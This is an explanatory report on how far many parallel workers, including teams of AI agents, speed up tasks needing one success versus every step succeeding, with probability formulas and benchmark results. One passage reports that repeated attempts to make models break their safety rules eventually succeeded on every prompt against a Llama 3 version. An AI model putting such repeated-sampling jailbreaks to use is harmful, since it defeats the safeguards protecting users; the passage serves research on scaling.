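# Any-heads and all-heads tasks: how far many workers can speed up work that must be done in order

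## What are any-heads and all-heads tasks?

Suppose someone drops a key in a park and a hundred people help look for it. The search ends as soon as one of them finds it, even if the other ninety-nine find nothing. Now suppose the same hundred people have to do a calculation a hundred lines long, in which each line uses the number on the line above. Nobody can start a line until the one before it is finished, so only one person can work at a time. The group finishes no sooner than one person working alone, and probably a little later, since they have to pass the paper along.

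The search for the key is an any-heads task and the calculation is an all-heads task. The names come from treating each attempt at a piece of work as a coin toss, with heads for success and tails for failure. An *any-heads task* ends as soon as one attempt, by any worker, succeeds. An *all-heads task* has a separate coin for each step and ends only when every coin has come up heads.

The difference matters more now that AI companies run large teams of agents. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps, sometimes for days. It can run code, look at the result and try something else. Copies can run side by side, so adding workers mostly means paying for more computing. Whether a thousand agents finish a job much sooner than ten depends a good deal on whether the job is more like the key or the calculation.

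Neither name is an established term. Pfaffelhuber (2026), in *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game*, uses "all-heads" for a different puzzle, in which a player tosses a set of coins, must put aside at least one head in every round, and loses if no coin shows heads. The distinction is old, though. Computer scientists speak of "AND" parallelism, where a program needs the results of all its parts, and "OR" parallelism, where the result of any one part is enough. Watt, in *An Analytic Model for Colluding Processes*, works out running times for the OR kind. Watt takes the term "collude" from the computer scientist Tony Hoare, and uses it for processes that pursue the same goal by different methods and all stop once one of them succeeds. The attempts in an any-heads task therefore need not be copies of each other. Watt's example is finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials,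 where one method is quick when the answer is large and another is quick when it is small. Finding out beforehand which case applies may take more work than it saves, so the program runs both methods and uses whichever finishes first.

### Why "all-heads" is not enough

A *worker* here is anyone or anything that can make an attempt, such as a person, a program or an agent. A *round* is the time one attempt at one step takes, and every worker makes one attempt per round. These definitions make it easy to show that "every coin must show heads" leaves the most important thing unspecified.

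The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby saw this long before anyone had agents to organise. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, wanted to know how a system with very many parts could ever settle into a stable state, if each part had only a fixed chance of settling in any given second. He compared three arrangements. Put into coins, with 1,000 fair coins and one second per toss, they go like this:

- Toss all 1,000 coins every second, and count only a second in which every one of them lands heads. The average wait is 2^1000 seconds, which in centuries is a number of 292 digits.
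- Toss one coin until it lands heads, leave it, and go on to the next. Each coin takes two tosses on average, so the whole row takes about 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour.
- Toss all 1,000 at once, leave the heads on the table, and toss only the tails again. This takes about 11 seconds.

All of these end with the same thousand heads. (The times that Ashby printed for the two quicker arrangements, eight minutes and half a second, are too short, because he multiplied by one half where he should have divided by it. The gulf he was pointing at is real.)

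Finishing in 11 seconds takes a thousand workers. A single person tossing one coin a second would take about 2,000 seconds whether or not the coins had to come in order, as long as coins that landed heads were not tossed again. A fixed order therefore slows the work only when there is more than one worker.

Ashby also gave a version in which someone at the roadside watches the last digit on the number-plates of passing cars, waiting for the digits 0 to 9 in order. If ten cars in a row must show them, about ten billion cars have to pass. If other cars can come in between, each digit takes ten cars on average, so the whole sequence takes about a hundred.

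### Three questions that sort the cases

How far workers can share a task depends on three separate things: how many successes the task needs, whether a later step must wait for an earlier one, and whether anyone can check a success when it happens and keep it.

A task usually needs either one success or all of them, though Watt points out that some tasks need several but not all. Whether a step has to wait depends on what it uses. Line 40 of the calculation uses the number on line 39, so nobody can complete it until line 39 is done.

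Checking and keeping needs more explanation, since it is where Ashby's impossible wait came from. Someone or something, called the *verifier*, has to tell successes from failures. For a computer program it may be a test suite, a set of small trials that the program must pass. For mathematics it may be *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website that uses Lean in this way. Volunteers connect their own agents, each agent picks an open problem and submits a proof, Lean checks it, and an accepted proof goes into a public record. Hundreds of agents can work there without getting in each other's way, because a failure on one problem doesn't affect the proofs already accepted on others. However, a verifier checks only the problem it is given,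 and some of the proofs on Left to Solve are valid answers to problems that somebody had mistranslated into Lean.

Partial successes can be kept without a checker in the ordinary sense, as in Ashby's example of a crystal growing in a solution. A molecule that happens to arrive in the right way sticks, and the next one can join it there. Even the smallest visible crystal holds billions of molecules, so no crystal would ever form if they all had to fall into position at the same instant.

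The answers give four cases.

| Case | Successes needed | Must a later step wait for an earlier one? | Can each success be checked and kept? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-heads | One | No | Yes, and the first one ends the task | A lost key |
| Separable all-heads | All | No | Yes | A hundred unrelated bugs |
| Ordered all-heads | All | Yes | Yes | A calculation done line by line |
| Joint all-heads | All | Makes no difference | No, only the whole run can be checked | A lock that gives no sign until every digit is right |

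In a *separable all-heads task*, workers can attempt the steps at the same time, and any step that succeeds stays done. In an *ordered all-heads task*, nobody can attempt a step until the previous step has succeeded. In a *joint all-heads task*, if any step fails, workers must attempt every step again.

Most real projects mix separable and ordered parts. A *dependency graph* is a diagram that shows which steps need the results of which others. Suppose a small website takes five steps of one day each: draw the pages, set up the database, write the code (which needs the drawings and the database), take the photographs, and publish (which needs the code and the photographs). The *work*, the total time of all the steps, is five days. The *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before, is three days, from drawing to coding to publishing. The project can't take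 less than three days, however many workers it has. Two workers are enough to finish in that time, if one sets up the database while the other draws, and one takes the photographs while the other codes.

The *speedup* is the time one worker needs for a task divided by the time n workers need, so here it is five thirds. For the hundred-line calculation, the work and the critical path are the same length, so the speedup is 1. *Parallel subagents*, UT Austin's course slides on agent teams, applies the diagram as a working rule that only steps that are independent of each other and whose inputs are ready should be started.

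When attempts can fail, extra workers can help with an ordered task. They can all attempt the current step at once, and one head moves the whole group to the next step. This saves repeated tries, but each step still takes at least one round. Tossing Ashby's coins in succession would therefore take at least 1,000 seconds however many workers there were, compared with 2,000 for one worker.

### Harder examples

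Guessing a password looks like a clear any-heads task, because one correct guess is enough, no guess depends on another, and a hundred workers can split the list of candidates. But a guess succeeds only if every character is right, which sounds like an all-heads task.

The combination lock that gives no sign until every digit is right can also be classed either way. Suppose it has four wheels, and so 10,000 combinations. If each digit counts as an attempt, opening the lock is a joint all-heads task, because three right digits and one wrong one look the same as four wrong ones. If each whole combination counts as an attempt, it is an any-heads task, and a hundred people, each with a copy of the lock, could try a hundred combinations each. The label therefore depends on what counts as one attempt. Extra workers do help with a joint task, because they can make more whole runs.

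But they are a poor substitute for a better verifier. If the lock clicked each time a wheel reached its digit, one person could open it in at most forty tries, ten per wheel. The hundred people with silent locks would each need about fifty tries on average before one of them succeeded.

Fixing a hundred unrelated bugs is a separable all-heads task. The program is right only when all hundred fixes are in, but each one can go to a different worker, and a fix that passes its tests stays in. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the search for security flaws in much the same way, by pointing individual agents at individual codebases. It matters that the bugs are unrelated, because two bugs in the same function may have separate names and reports, yet repairing one can still break the repair of the other. The UT Austin slides list as a common misunderstanding the idea that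 two subtasks are safe to run in parallel because they have different names.

A chain of lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a theorem, is harder to classify. If the proof of each lemma uses the one before, and nobody knows what the next lemma should say, the chain must be worked out in order, like the line-by-line calculation. But once a plan fixes all the statements, one worker can assume lemma 4 and use it to prove lemma 5 while another is still proving lemma 4. This is impossible in the calculation, because computing line 40 requires the actual number from line 39. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) gives an example of a large team working on a proof with a known route, in which 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

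Pregnancy is the best-known example of a task that nobody can share. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, used it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book on why software projects run late. He remarked that bearing a child takes nine months, however many women take part. In this report's terms, pregnancy is an ordered all-heads task whose critical path is as long as its work, because each stage builds on the one before and no second person can take over a stage. Nine women can have nine children in nine months, an average of one a month, but those are nine separate tasks done in parallel, and the first child arrives no earlier.

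Some research and engineering work must also be done in order, though less strictly. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone must find an improvement, build it in and test it, probably several times. Unlike in Brooks's example, some of this order comes from the tools available. Trammell adds that an accurate enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers run tests in parallel.

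### Sooner, likelier or cheaper

"Do extra workers help?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ for the same task. Extra workers might shorten the time to finish, which is what the speedup measures, raise the chance of finishing at all, or change the workers' combined effort.

Adding workers can save time while increasing the total work, even when the task needs only one head. One person tossing a fair coin needs two tosses on average to get a head. A hundred people tossing at once will almost certainly get one in the first round, which halves the time but takes a hundred tosses instead of two. Watt notes the same loss with colluding processes, where the work on every process that does not succeed is wasted, apart from any partial results they share. This matters much less when success is rare, because a lone worker would have had to make most of those failed attempts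 anyway. Cooperation between agents also adds expense. According to the UT Austin slides, multi-agent work can cost up to about 15 times as much as a chat with one model.

The chance of finishing matters most when time or patience is limited. If each attempt has a one in a hundred chance of success and there is time for ten rounds, a single worker succeeds about one time in ten, while a hundred workers are almost certain to succeed. This assumes that the attempts are independent. Trammell points out that copies of one AI model have highly correlated biases. In the extreme case, a hundred copies with the same blind spot all succeed or fail together, so they are no more likely to succeed than one copy.

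Speedup has no meaning for a task that one worker would never finish, because there is no single-worker time to divide by. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports one such task, which no single agent could solve but which a team solved reliably when its members shared their findings. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam distinguishes speed from the ability to solve harder problems. He argues from the experiments so far that adding agents mostly increases speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as the team grows. The single task in Park and colleagues' paper does not overturn this general pattern, but it shows that a team's chance of success needs to be measured separately from its speed.

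## How much do extra workers speed up a task that needs only one success?

Suppose each attempt at an any-heads task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1-p. If n workers make one attempt each in a round, they all fail with probability (1-p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1-(1-p)^n.

Let q be the chance that a round succeeds, and W the average number of rounds until the first success. The team always spends one round, and with probability 1-q it is then back where it started. So W = 1 + (1-q)W, which gives W = 1/q. Since q = 1-(1-p)^n, the average is 1/(1-(1-p)^n) rounds.

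If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the numbers are:

| Workers | Chance of success in a round | Average rounds | Speedup | Average attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 100 | 10 | 1,005 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 95 | 1,050 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 632 | 1,582 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If each of n workers has probability p of succeeding in a round, the speedup is (1-(1-p)^n)/p. This is close to n while n is well below 1/p, because two workers rarely succeed in the same round. When p is 1/1,000, a team of 1,000 workers averages one success per round, but about 37% of rounds have none and about 26% have two or more, of which the team needs only one. The speedup cannot exceed 1/p, since a lone worker needs 1/p rounds on average and every team needs at least one.

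Hard tasks can therefore benefit from more workers than easy ones can. A thousand workers are almost exactly a thousand times as fast as one if p is one in a million, but no number of workers is more than twice as fast as one if p is a half. In the table, going from 1,000 workers to 10,000 saves only slightly more than half a round and takes over six times as many attempts.

Workers can do better than independent attempts by dividing the possibilities among themselves. If the right password is one of 1,000 on a list, 1,000 workers who each try a different one are certain to find it in the first round, whereas workers who each pick at random have a 63% chance. Possible ideas for a proof or a program are much harder to divide up because nobody has a complete list of them.

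### Copies that fail together

For AI agents, p is usually an average over a set of problems, and the average can be badly misleading. Suppose that half the problems have p = 1/500, and the other half have p = 0 for every copy of the model. The average is still 1/1000. In one round, ten workers per problem solve about 1% of the problems, just as in the table, so a small trial would not reveal the difference. But a thousand workers per problem solve 43%, instead of the 63% they would solve if every problem had p = 1/1000, and ten thousand solve 50% instead of nearly all. A million would still solve 50%, because although the copies' attempts at a problem may be independent, they all have the same p, which is zero for half the problems.

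*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real example using 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved the average problem on 27% of its attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. They actually solved 61%, because there were 44 problems that the model almost never solved.

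Adding a different model helps less when both models tend to fail on the same problems. Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, failed on most of the problems that Llama failed on. Iyengar found that splitting the attempts between the two raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. Even together, 175 different agent systems left 26 of the 500 software bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified unsolved.

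The same thing happens in searches that have nothing to do with language models. Cazenave (2026), in *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design*, ran 100 copies of a program that looks for RNA sequences that fold into a given shape. The any-heads formula described the easy puzzles well and the hard ones badly. On a hard puzzle, the copies arrived at the same partial designs and got stuck on the same faults. (Sharing their best designs helped a good deal: on one puzzle the copies reached in 28 minutes a stage that independent copies took five hours to reach.)

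Training can also make copies of a language model more alike. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that several research groups have found that training a model on worked reasoning often raises its success rate on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. It notes that researchers commonly attribute this to less varied reasoning. In the formula, a model that gives the same answer every time has a p of either 0 or 1 on each problem, so more attempts don't improve its chance of success.

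### What repeated sampling has achieved

In AI research, *repeated sampling* means having a model make many separate attempts at the same problem. *Coverage* is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave several models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. They also tested an agent on real software bugs, counting a whole session of reading and editing code as one attempt. The agent fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts by the agent's cheap model fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

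Gemma-2B and the Pythia models are long out of date, but their results show how far real problems depart from the simple formula. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems on one attempt. If every problem had that same chance of being solved on each attempt, Gemma-2B would have solved 86% of them in 10,000 attempts, but it solved only 7.1%. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts.

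Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the slow improvement. On a single problem, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1-p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, so each further batch of attempts cuts it by the same factor. Across a whole benchmark, the shortfall often shrinks only as a power law. Each *tenfold increase* in attempts then cuts it by the same factor. (They measured the shortfall as the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the unsolved share when that share is small.)

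The unsolved share falls slowly because some problems are very hard. Let p be a model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k, but not those with p well below it. So the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If that share is proportional to (1/k)^b for some number b, then the unsolved share is too, roughly. With b = 0.3, for example, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

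Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on mathematics problems and on attempts to get models to break their safety rules. Results for each individual problem or prompt followed the exponential curve, even in the one case where the average did not follow a power law. In that case, every prompt succeeded against a version of Llama 3 within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no especially hard prompts to slow the average down.

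Nobody can tell from a string of failures whether more workers would help. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 attempts will all fail, which is also what would happen if p were 0. A few hundred thousand more attempts would probably solve the problem if p is one in 100,000, but they would be wasted if p is 0.

The newest models have a much higher single-attempt success rate (p), but their success rate over several attempts is still well below what the formula predicts. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and repair security flaws in real software. They point out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must fix them all, so attack is an any-heads task and defence an all-heads one. Repeating the whole repair is an any-heads task, because one complete repair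 is enough. *CUA-SWE* (2026) covers software with a visual interface, including games, and *Multi-step SWE* (2026) covers coding tasks in which each step builds on the agent's own earlier code. The last column of the table applies the formula to the single-attempt rate, as if all tasks were equally hard.

| Benchmark and model | One attempt | At least one success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% (4 attempts) | 98.8% |
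| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% (4 attempts) | 98.4% |
| *CUA-SWE*, game tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 37.9% | 62.1% (3 attempts) | 76% |
| *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% (4 attempts) | 56% |

GPT-6 Astra gained so little on the security tasks because its results were consistent. It succeeded on all four attempts at 138 of the 250 tasks and failed on all four at 68, so the outcome varied on only 44. Mixing models helped more here than it did with Iyengar's small models. The three leading agents together solved 226 tasks, while the best of them alone solved 198, but the three had twelve attempts per task between them instead of four.

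When p is zero, more attempts don't help, but a better model can raise p. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the share of a set of hard mathematics problems that GPT-5 solved at least once appeared to level off below 50% over 32 runs. Newer models have since passed that level.

### Picking out the success

All these coverage figures assume that someone can recognise the successful attempt. Otherwise, the workers produce many answers and no one can tell which, if any, is right.

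Even a slightly unreliable verifier can undo most of the gain. Suppose again that p is 1/1000, and that the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Ten thousand workers then produce about 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones that pass, so someone who picks an accepted answer at random is right about 9% of the time. More workers don't improve those odds, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Iyengar gives a general formula for n attempts. If each attempt is accepted with probability s, and is both right and accepted with probability a, then the chance of picking a right answer is (a/s)(1-(1-s)^n), which never exceeds a/s.

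Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this ceiling in programming, where the verifier is usually a set of tests that can miss bugs. When they penalized faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be harder, and a program that passes the tests for a harder problem is more likely to be faulty. Proof checkers are the important exception, since a proof that passes is a correct proof of the statement as written. Ten thousand attempts are therefore much more useful for a formal proof than for a program with weak tests.

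Without a verifier, the usual substitute is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. This works when the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased Llama's coverage on MATH, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, majority voting and a model trained to score answers barely improved, with the best result rising from 40.5% to 41.4%.

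Combining votes from copies of a model also helps much less than combining the same number of independent votes. If the errors of any two answers have correlation r, the average of n answers is worth about n/(1+(n-1)r) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an r of 0.906 for one set of rough numerical estimates, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Using different models helps, but not by much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones.

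*ScaleDiag* (2026) found the same gap in a task where models must locate where to click on a screen. The share of items with at least one correct attempt was 5 to 11 percentage points higher with eight attempts than with one. Choosing the most central of the eight points recovered almost none of this gain, and for some models it slightly lowered accuracy. The right answer often appeared only once or twice among the eight.

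### Attempts of different lengths

So far we have assumed that every attempt takes exactly one round. Real attempts vary in length, and if n workers start together, the team finishes when the shortest successful run does. The speedup depends on how the running times are distributed.

The simplest case is when run times follow an exponential distribution, which means a run is equally likely to finish in the next minute whether it has been going for a minute or a week. With n runs going, the chance that one finishes in the next moment is n times as large, so the average wait is 1/n as long. The speedup is exactly n, with no upper limit. According to *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024), researchers have proved proportional speedup for independent searches only in this case.

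Most tasks also have a minimum time that even the luckiest run must take. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (Truchet, Richoux and Codognet, 2012) works out how this minimum limits the speedup. Suppose every run takes a fixed 100 minutes plus an exponential wait that averages 1,000 minutes. One worker needs 1,100 minutes on average. Ten workers cut the average wait to 100 minutes, for a total of 200 and a speedup of 5.5. A hundred workers get a speedup of 10, and no number of workers can exceed 11, because the fixed 100 minutes always remain.

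In general, the speedup can't exceed the average length of a run divided by the shortest possible length. In the coin model this limit is 1/p, because a lone worker averages 1/p rounds and the shortest possible run is one round. Truchet and colleagues compared their predictions with real searches on three standard puzzles. The two matched closely up to 100 processors and differed by about 20% at 256.

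Extra workers can also give *more* than proportional speedup when some runs take much longer than others. Suppose half of all runs take one hour, and the other half pursue a dead end and take 100. One worker needs 50.5 hours on average. Five workers finish in an hour unless all five pursue dead ends, which happens one time in 32, so they average about 4.1 hours and are about 12 times as fast as one worker.

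Some searches take infinitely long on average for one searcher but not for several. *First passages for a search by a swarm of independent random searchers* (2011) describes how this happens: each extra searcher makes very long searches rarer. For example, if the chance that one searcher is still looking after time t falls in proportion to 1/√t, three searchers are enough to make the average finite.

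But much of this advantage comes from comparing the team with a lone worker who never abandons a run. In the example with blind alleys, a worker who restarted after every hour without success would need only two hours on average, and five workers would be about twice as fast. Watt shows that a single processor can also gain by running several attempts in turns. In the example, five attempts taken in turns would finish after about 20 hours instead of 50. One worker can always imitate n workers in this way at 1/n of the speed. So, apart from time lost to switching, no team of n is more than n times as fast as a lone worker with the best strategy. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) similarly notes that search programs for logic problems can achieve more than proportional speedup only where restarts are useful, and not always then.

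Fresh starts can help AI agents too. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026), independent attempts did better at competitive programming than agent methods of the same cost. In some failed runs, the agents tried one similar wrong approach after another.

### Racing whole runs

A task whose steps must be done in order can still gain from parallel workers if each worker attempts the whole task. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes M1-Parallel, a system that starts several teams of agents on the same question at once, each with its own plan, and stops them all when the first team returns an answer. The agents used GPT-4o, and the questions came from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code.

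For one question, all three teams had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They needed the birthplaces before they could find the coordinates, so none of them could do the two steps at the same time. One team wrote a short program to look up the coordinates and had the right answer in 130 seconds. Another relied on the model's existing knowledge and took 169 seconds. The third searched the web for one city after another and gave a wrong answer after 808 seconds.

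Each team's work is still an ordered all-heads task, but the teams together face an any-heads task, because one finished run is enough and no team needs anything from another. Extra teams make it more likely that some team finds a short route, but they don't shorten any step. On the easiest of the three levels of questions, the fastest team averaged 125 seconds and 5 steps, and the slowest averaged 301 seconds and 12 steps.

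Three teams were 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one, and five teams were 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast. The gains were modest because the teams' running times varied too little. If the times had followed an exponential distribution, the slowest of three teams would have taken 5.5 times as long as the fastest on average. It actually took about 2.4 times as long on the easiest questions and 1.7 times as long on the hardest. Five teams did only 2.2 to 2.6 times as much work in total as one, because the losing teams stopped early.

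M1-Parallel has no verifier, so it accepts the first answer, whether or not it is right. The teams therefore saved time without solving more questions. In a slower version, Zhang and colleagues let all three teams finish and had a model choose among their answers. This solved three more of the 53 easiest questions and five more of the 86 mid-level questions, but a perfect verifier would have found more right answers among the same runs. Asking for deliberately different plans worked no better than asking for a plan several times, and some of the plans differed only by including unnecessary steps.

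Racing has a serious drawback when the chain of steps is long and success is uncertain, because a run that fails at the last step counts for no more than one that fails at the first. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed 18.5% of its runs. Nine models each made four runs at every task, and on 38 of the 69 tasks all 36 runs failed.

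## How much do extra workers speed up a task in which every step must succeed?

When workers race to complete whole runs, every run that fails wastes its finished steps. If someone can check each step as it succeeds and keep the result, a failure wastes only one attempt. For example, a task might have 100 steps, each a fair coin flip that must land heads. One worker who keeps each head needs 200 rounds on average, and the order of the steps makes a difference only when there are more workers, when it matters a great deal.

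### Steps in a fixed order

When all n workers attempt the current step of an ordered task, each step is itself an any-heads task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a task of k steps therefore takes k/(1-(1-p)^n) rounds on average.

With 100 fair coins, one worker takes 200 rounds on average, two take 133, five take 103 and ten take 100.1. Adding more workers beyond ten could save at most another tenth of a round.

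A lone worker needs k/p rounds, and dividing that by the team's time gives a speedup of (1-(1-p)^n)/p, the same as for a single any-heads task. The number of steps cancels out, so a chain of a million steps speeds up by the same factor as a chain of ten. As the team grows, its time falls towards k rounds and the speedup rises towards 1/p. Extra workers eliminate only the rounds in which everybody fails. Each of the k steps still needs a round in which it succeeds, and that round must end before the next step can begin.

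The maximum speedup, 1/p, is only 2 for fair coins, but it is much higher for harder steps. If each attempt succeeds one time in a hundred, one worker needs 10,000 rounds for the 100 steps, and 9,900 of them are failures. A hundred workers need about 158 rounds, a speedup of 63, even though the steps must still be done in order. A thousand workers get very close to the minimum of 100 rounds.

According to the slides from UT Austin, one dependency can block sixteen agents at once. How much this matters depends on p, the chance that an attempt at the blocking step succeeds. If p is 0.9, fifteen of the agents add almost nothing, since no team can be more than 1.11 times as fast as one worker. If p is 0.01, all sixteen can attempt the step, and they finish it nearly 15 times as fast as one agent would, provided that their attempts are independent.

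With easy steps, a team can be slower than one worker. At p = 0.9, a lone worker spends 1.11 rounds on each step. If team members spend more than a ninth of a round per step telling each other the result, the lone worker finishes first.

The formula also assumes that the whole team benefits from every success. Suppose instead that each of 100 workers has a separate row of 100 fair coins, and the team stops when one worker completes a row. Good and bad luck largely cancel within each row, so most rows take close to 200 rounds, and the quickest takes about 167. The same workers need only 100 rounds if they all move on to the next coin whenever one of them gets a head.

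### Steps side by side

Now suppose the 100 fair coins can be flipped in any order, and each coin has its own worker. About half the remaining coins land heads in each round, which leaves roughly 50, then 25, then 12, then 6. The chance that all k coins have landed heads within t rounds is (1-(1/2)^t)^k, so the average time is close to log2(k) + 1.33 rounds, where log2(k) is the number of times k must be halved to reach 1. For 100 coins that is about 8 rounds. Doubling both the coins and the workers adds only one round, so a million workers with a coin each would need about 21 rounds.

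In this arrangement, the whole set has to wait for its slowest coin, so Ashby's 1,000 coins take about 11 seconds, although a single coin takes 2 seconds on average. Ashby put the time for the whole set at about 1/p, which is the average wait for a single coin.

With 100 coins the speedup is 200/8, or 25, a quarter of the number of workers. The workers still make only about 200 tosses in total, though they could make 800 in eight rounds, so they are idle three-quarters of the time.

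Most of this waiting is avoidable if workers who have finished can help with the coins that remain. Each remaining coin then has about two workers in the second round and about eight in the third. The task takes just over three rounds on average, a speedup of about 64.

Idle time also slows teams of AI agents. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a test by the AI company Cohere in which a leading agent divided the job of rebuilding a program among worker agents. When the leader carried on with its own part of the job instead of waiting for the workers to report back, the team finished in 19.5% less time. The programs passed 63.2% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 63.1% when the leader waited. The test measured the delay from one idle leader, and a team whose workers also wait for each other could lose more time.

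The table gives the average number of rounds for 100 steps. In the columns where steps can be done in any order, free workers always join the unfinished steps.

| Workers | Fair coins, fixed order | Fair coins, any order | p = 1/100, fixed order | p = 1/100, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100.1 | 21 | 1,046 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.1 | 158 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.1 | 100 | 12 |

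With fair coins, a fixed order makes the task take about five times as long for ten workers and about 32 times as long for a hundred. With hard steps, the order adds less than 5% to the time for ten workers and only about 50% for a hundred. The order becomes the main obstacle once there are more than about 1/p workers, because somebody then succeeds in most rounds and extra attempts at the same step are mostly wasted. If the steps can be done in parallel, the extra workers can attempt other steps, so the task can use up to about k times as many workers.

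### All or nothing

If the 100 fair coins form a joint task, a run succeeds with probability (1/2)^100, or about one in 10^30. A billion workers would be almost exactly a billion times as fast as one worker, by far the largest speedup in any of these examples. But at one toss a second, they would still need about four million billion years on average, some 300,000 times the age of the universe.

If we count whole runs, a joint task is an any-heads task with p^k in place of p. The speedup can therefore reach 1/p^k, but the task always takes at least as many rounds as one run. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, about 37% of runs succeed, so a lone worker needs 2.7 runs on average and a large team needs one. When steps are this reliable, having nobody to check them adds little time.

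How often someone can check the work also matters a great deal. Suppose the 100 fair coins come in ten blocks of ten, and a block is kept once all its coins land heads in the same run. A run of ten succeeds one time in 1,024. A lone worker who does the blocks in order needs 102,400 rounds on average, but a thousand workers who all try the current block need only about 160. A large team can therefore make up for a verifier that checks only every ten steps, but no team could make up for one that checks only after a hundred.

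Ashby met the same problem with a machine called the homeostat, which changed its own settings at random until it became stable. Suppose, he wrote, that each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that the machine takes a second on average to find one that suits a single environment. Finding a setting that suits three environments at once would take 100 seconds, and finding one that suits twenty would take about 3.2 billion centuries. Children plainly don't learn like this, since a child still knows two times two after learning two times three.

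Ashby's remedy was to divide the machine into separate parts, each of which could find a stable setting and keep it while the others went on searching. But he thought that completely separate parts could not represent a complex living thing. For example, a learner who can only just keep a car in the middle of the road may send it towards the pavement when trying to change gear. A head in the coin model stays a head, but a finished step in real work is kept only if later steps leave it intact.

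### Two watchmakers

Ten years later Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, illustrated the advantage of keeping partial results with a story. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses the story to explain why so many complex things, from living bodies to empires, consist of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each make watches of 1,000 pieces, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart, and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

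Tempus's watch is close to a joint task, except that he knows at once when a run has failed. Simon supposed a 1 in 100 chance that the telephone rings while a watchmaker is adding a piece, and estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The correct figure is about half that. In his suggestions for classroom discussion of Simon's paper, Saltzer (1996) credits Nancy Lynch with noticing the error and Tom Leighton with the method that corrects it.

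The method works backwards from the last piece. Let T be the average number of tries it takes to add one piece without an interruption, here 1/0.99. Let S_k be the average number of steps, including wasted ones, needed to complete a unit of k pieces. Each try at the last piece requires a fresh unit of k-1 pieces, so

S_k = T + T × S_(k-1) = T + T^2 + ... + T^k.

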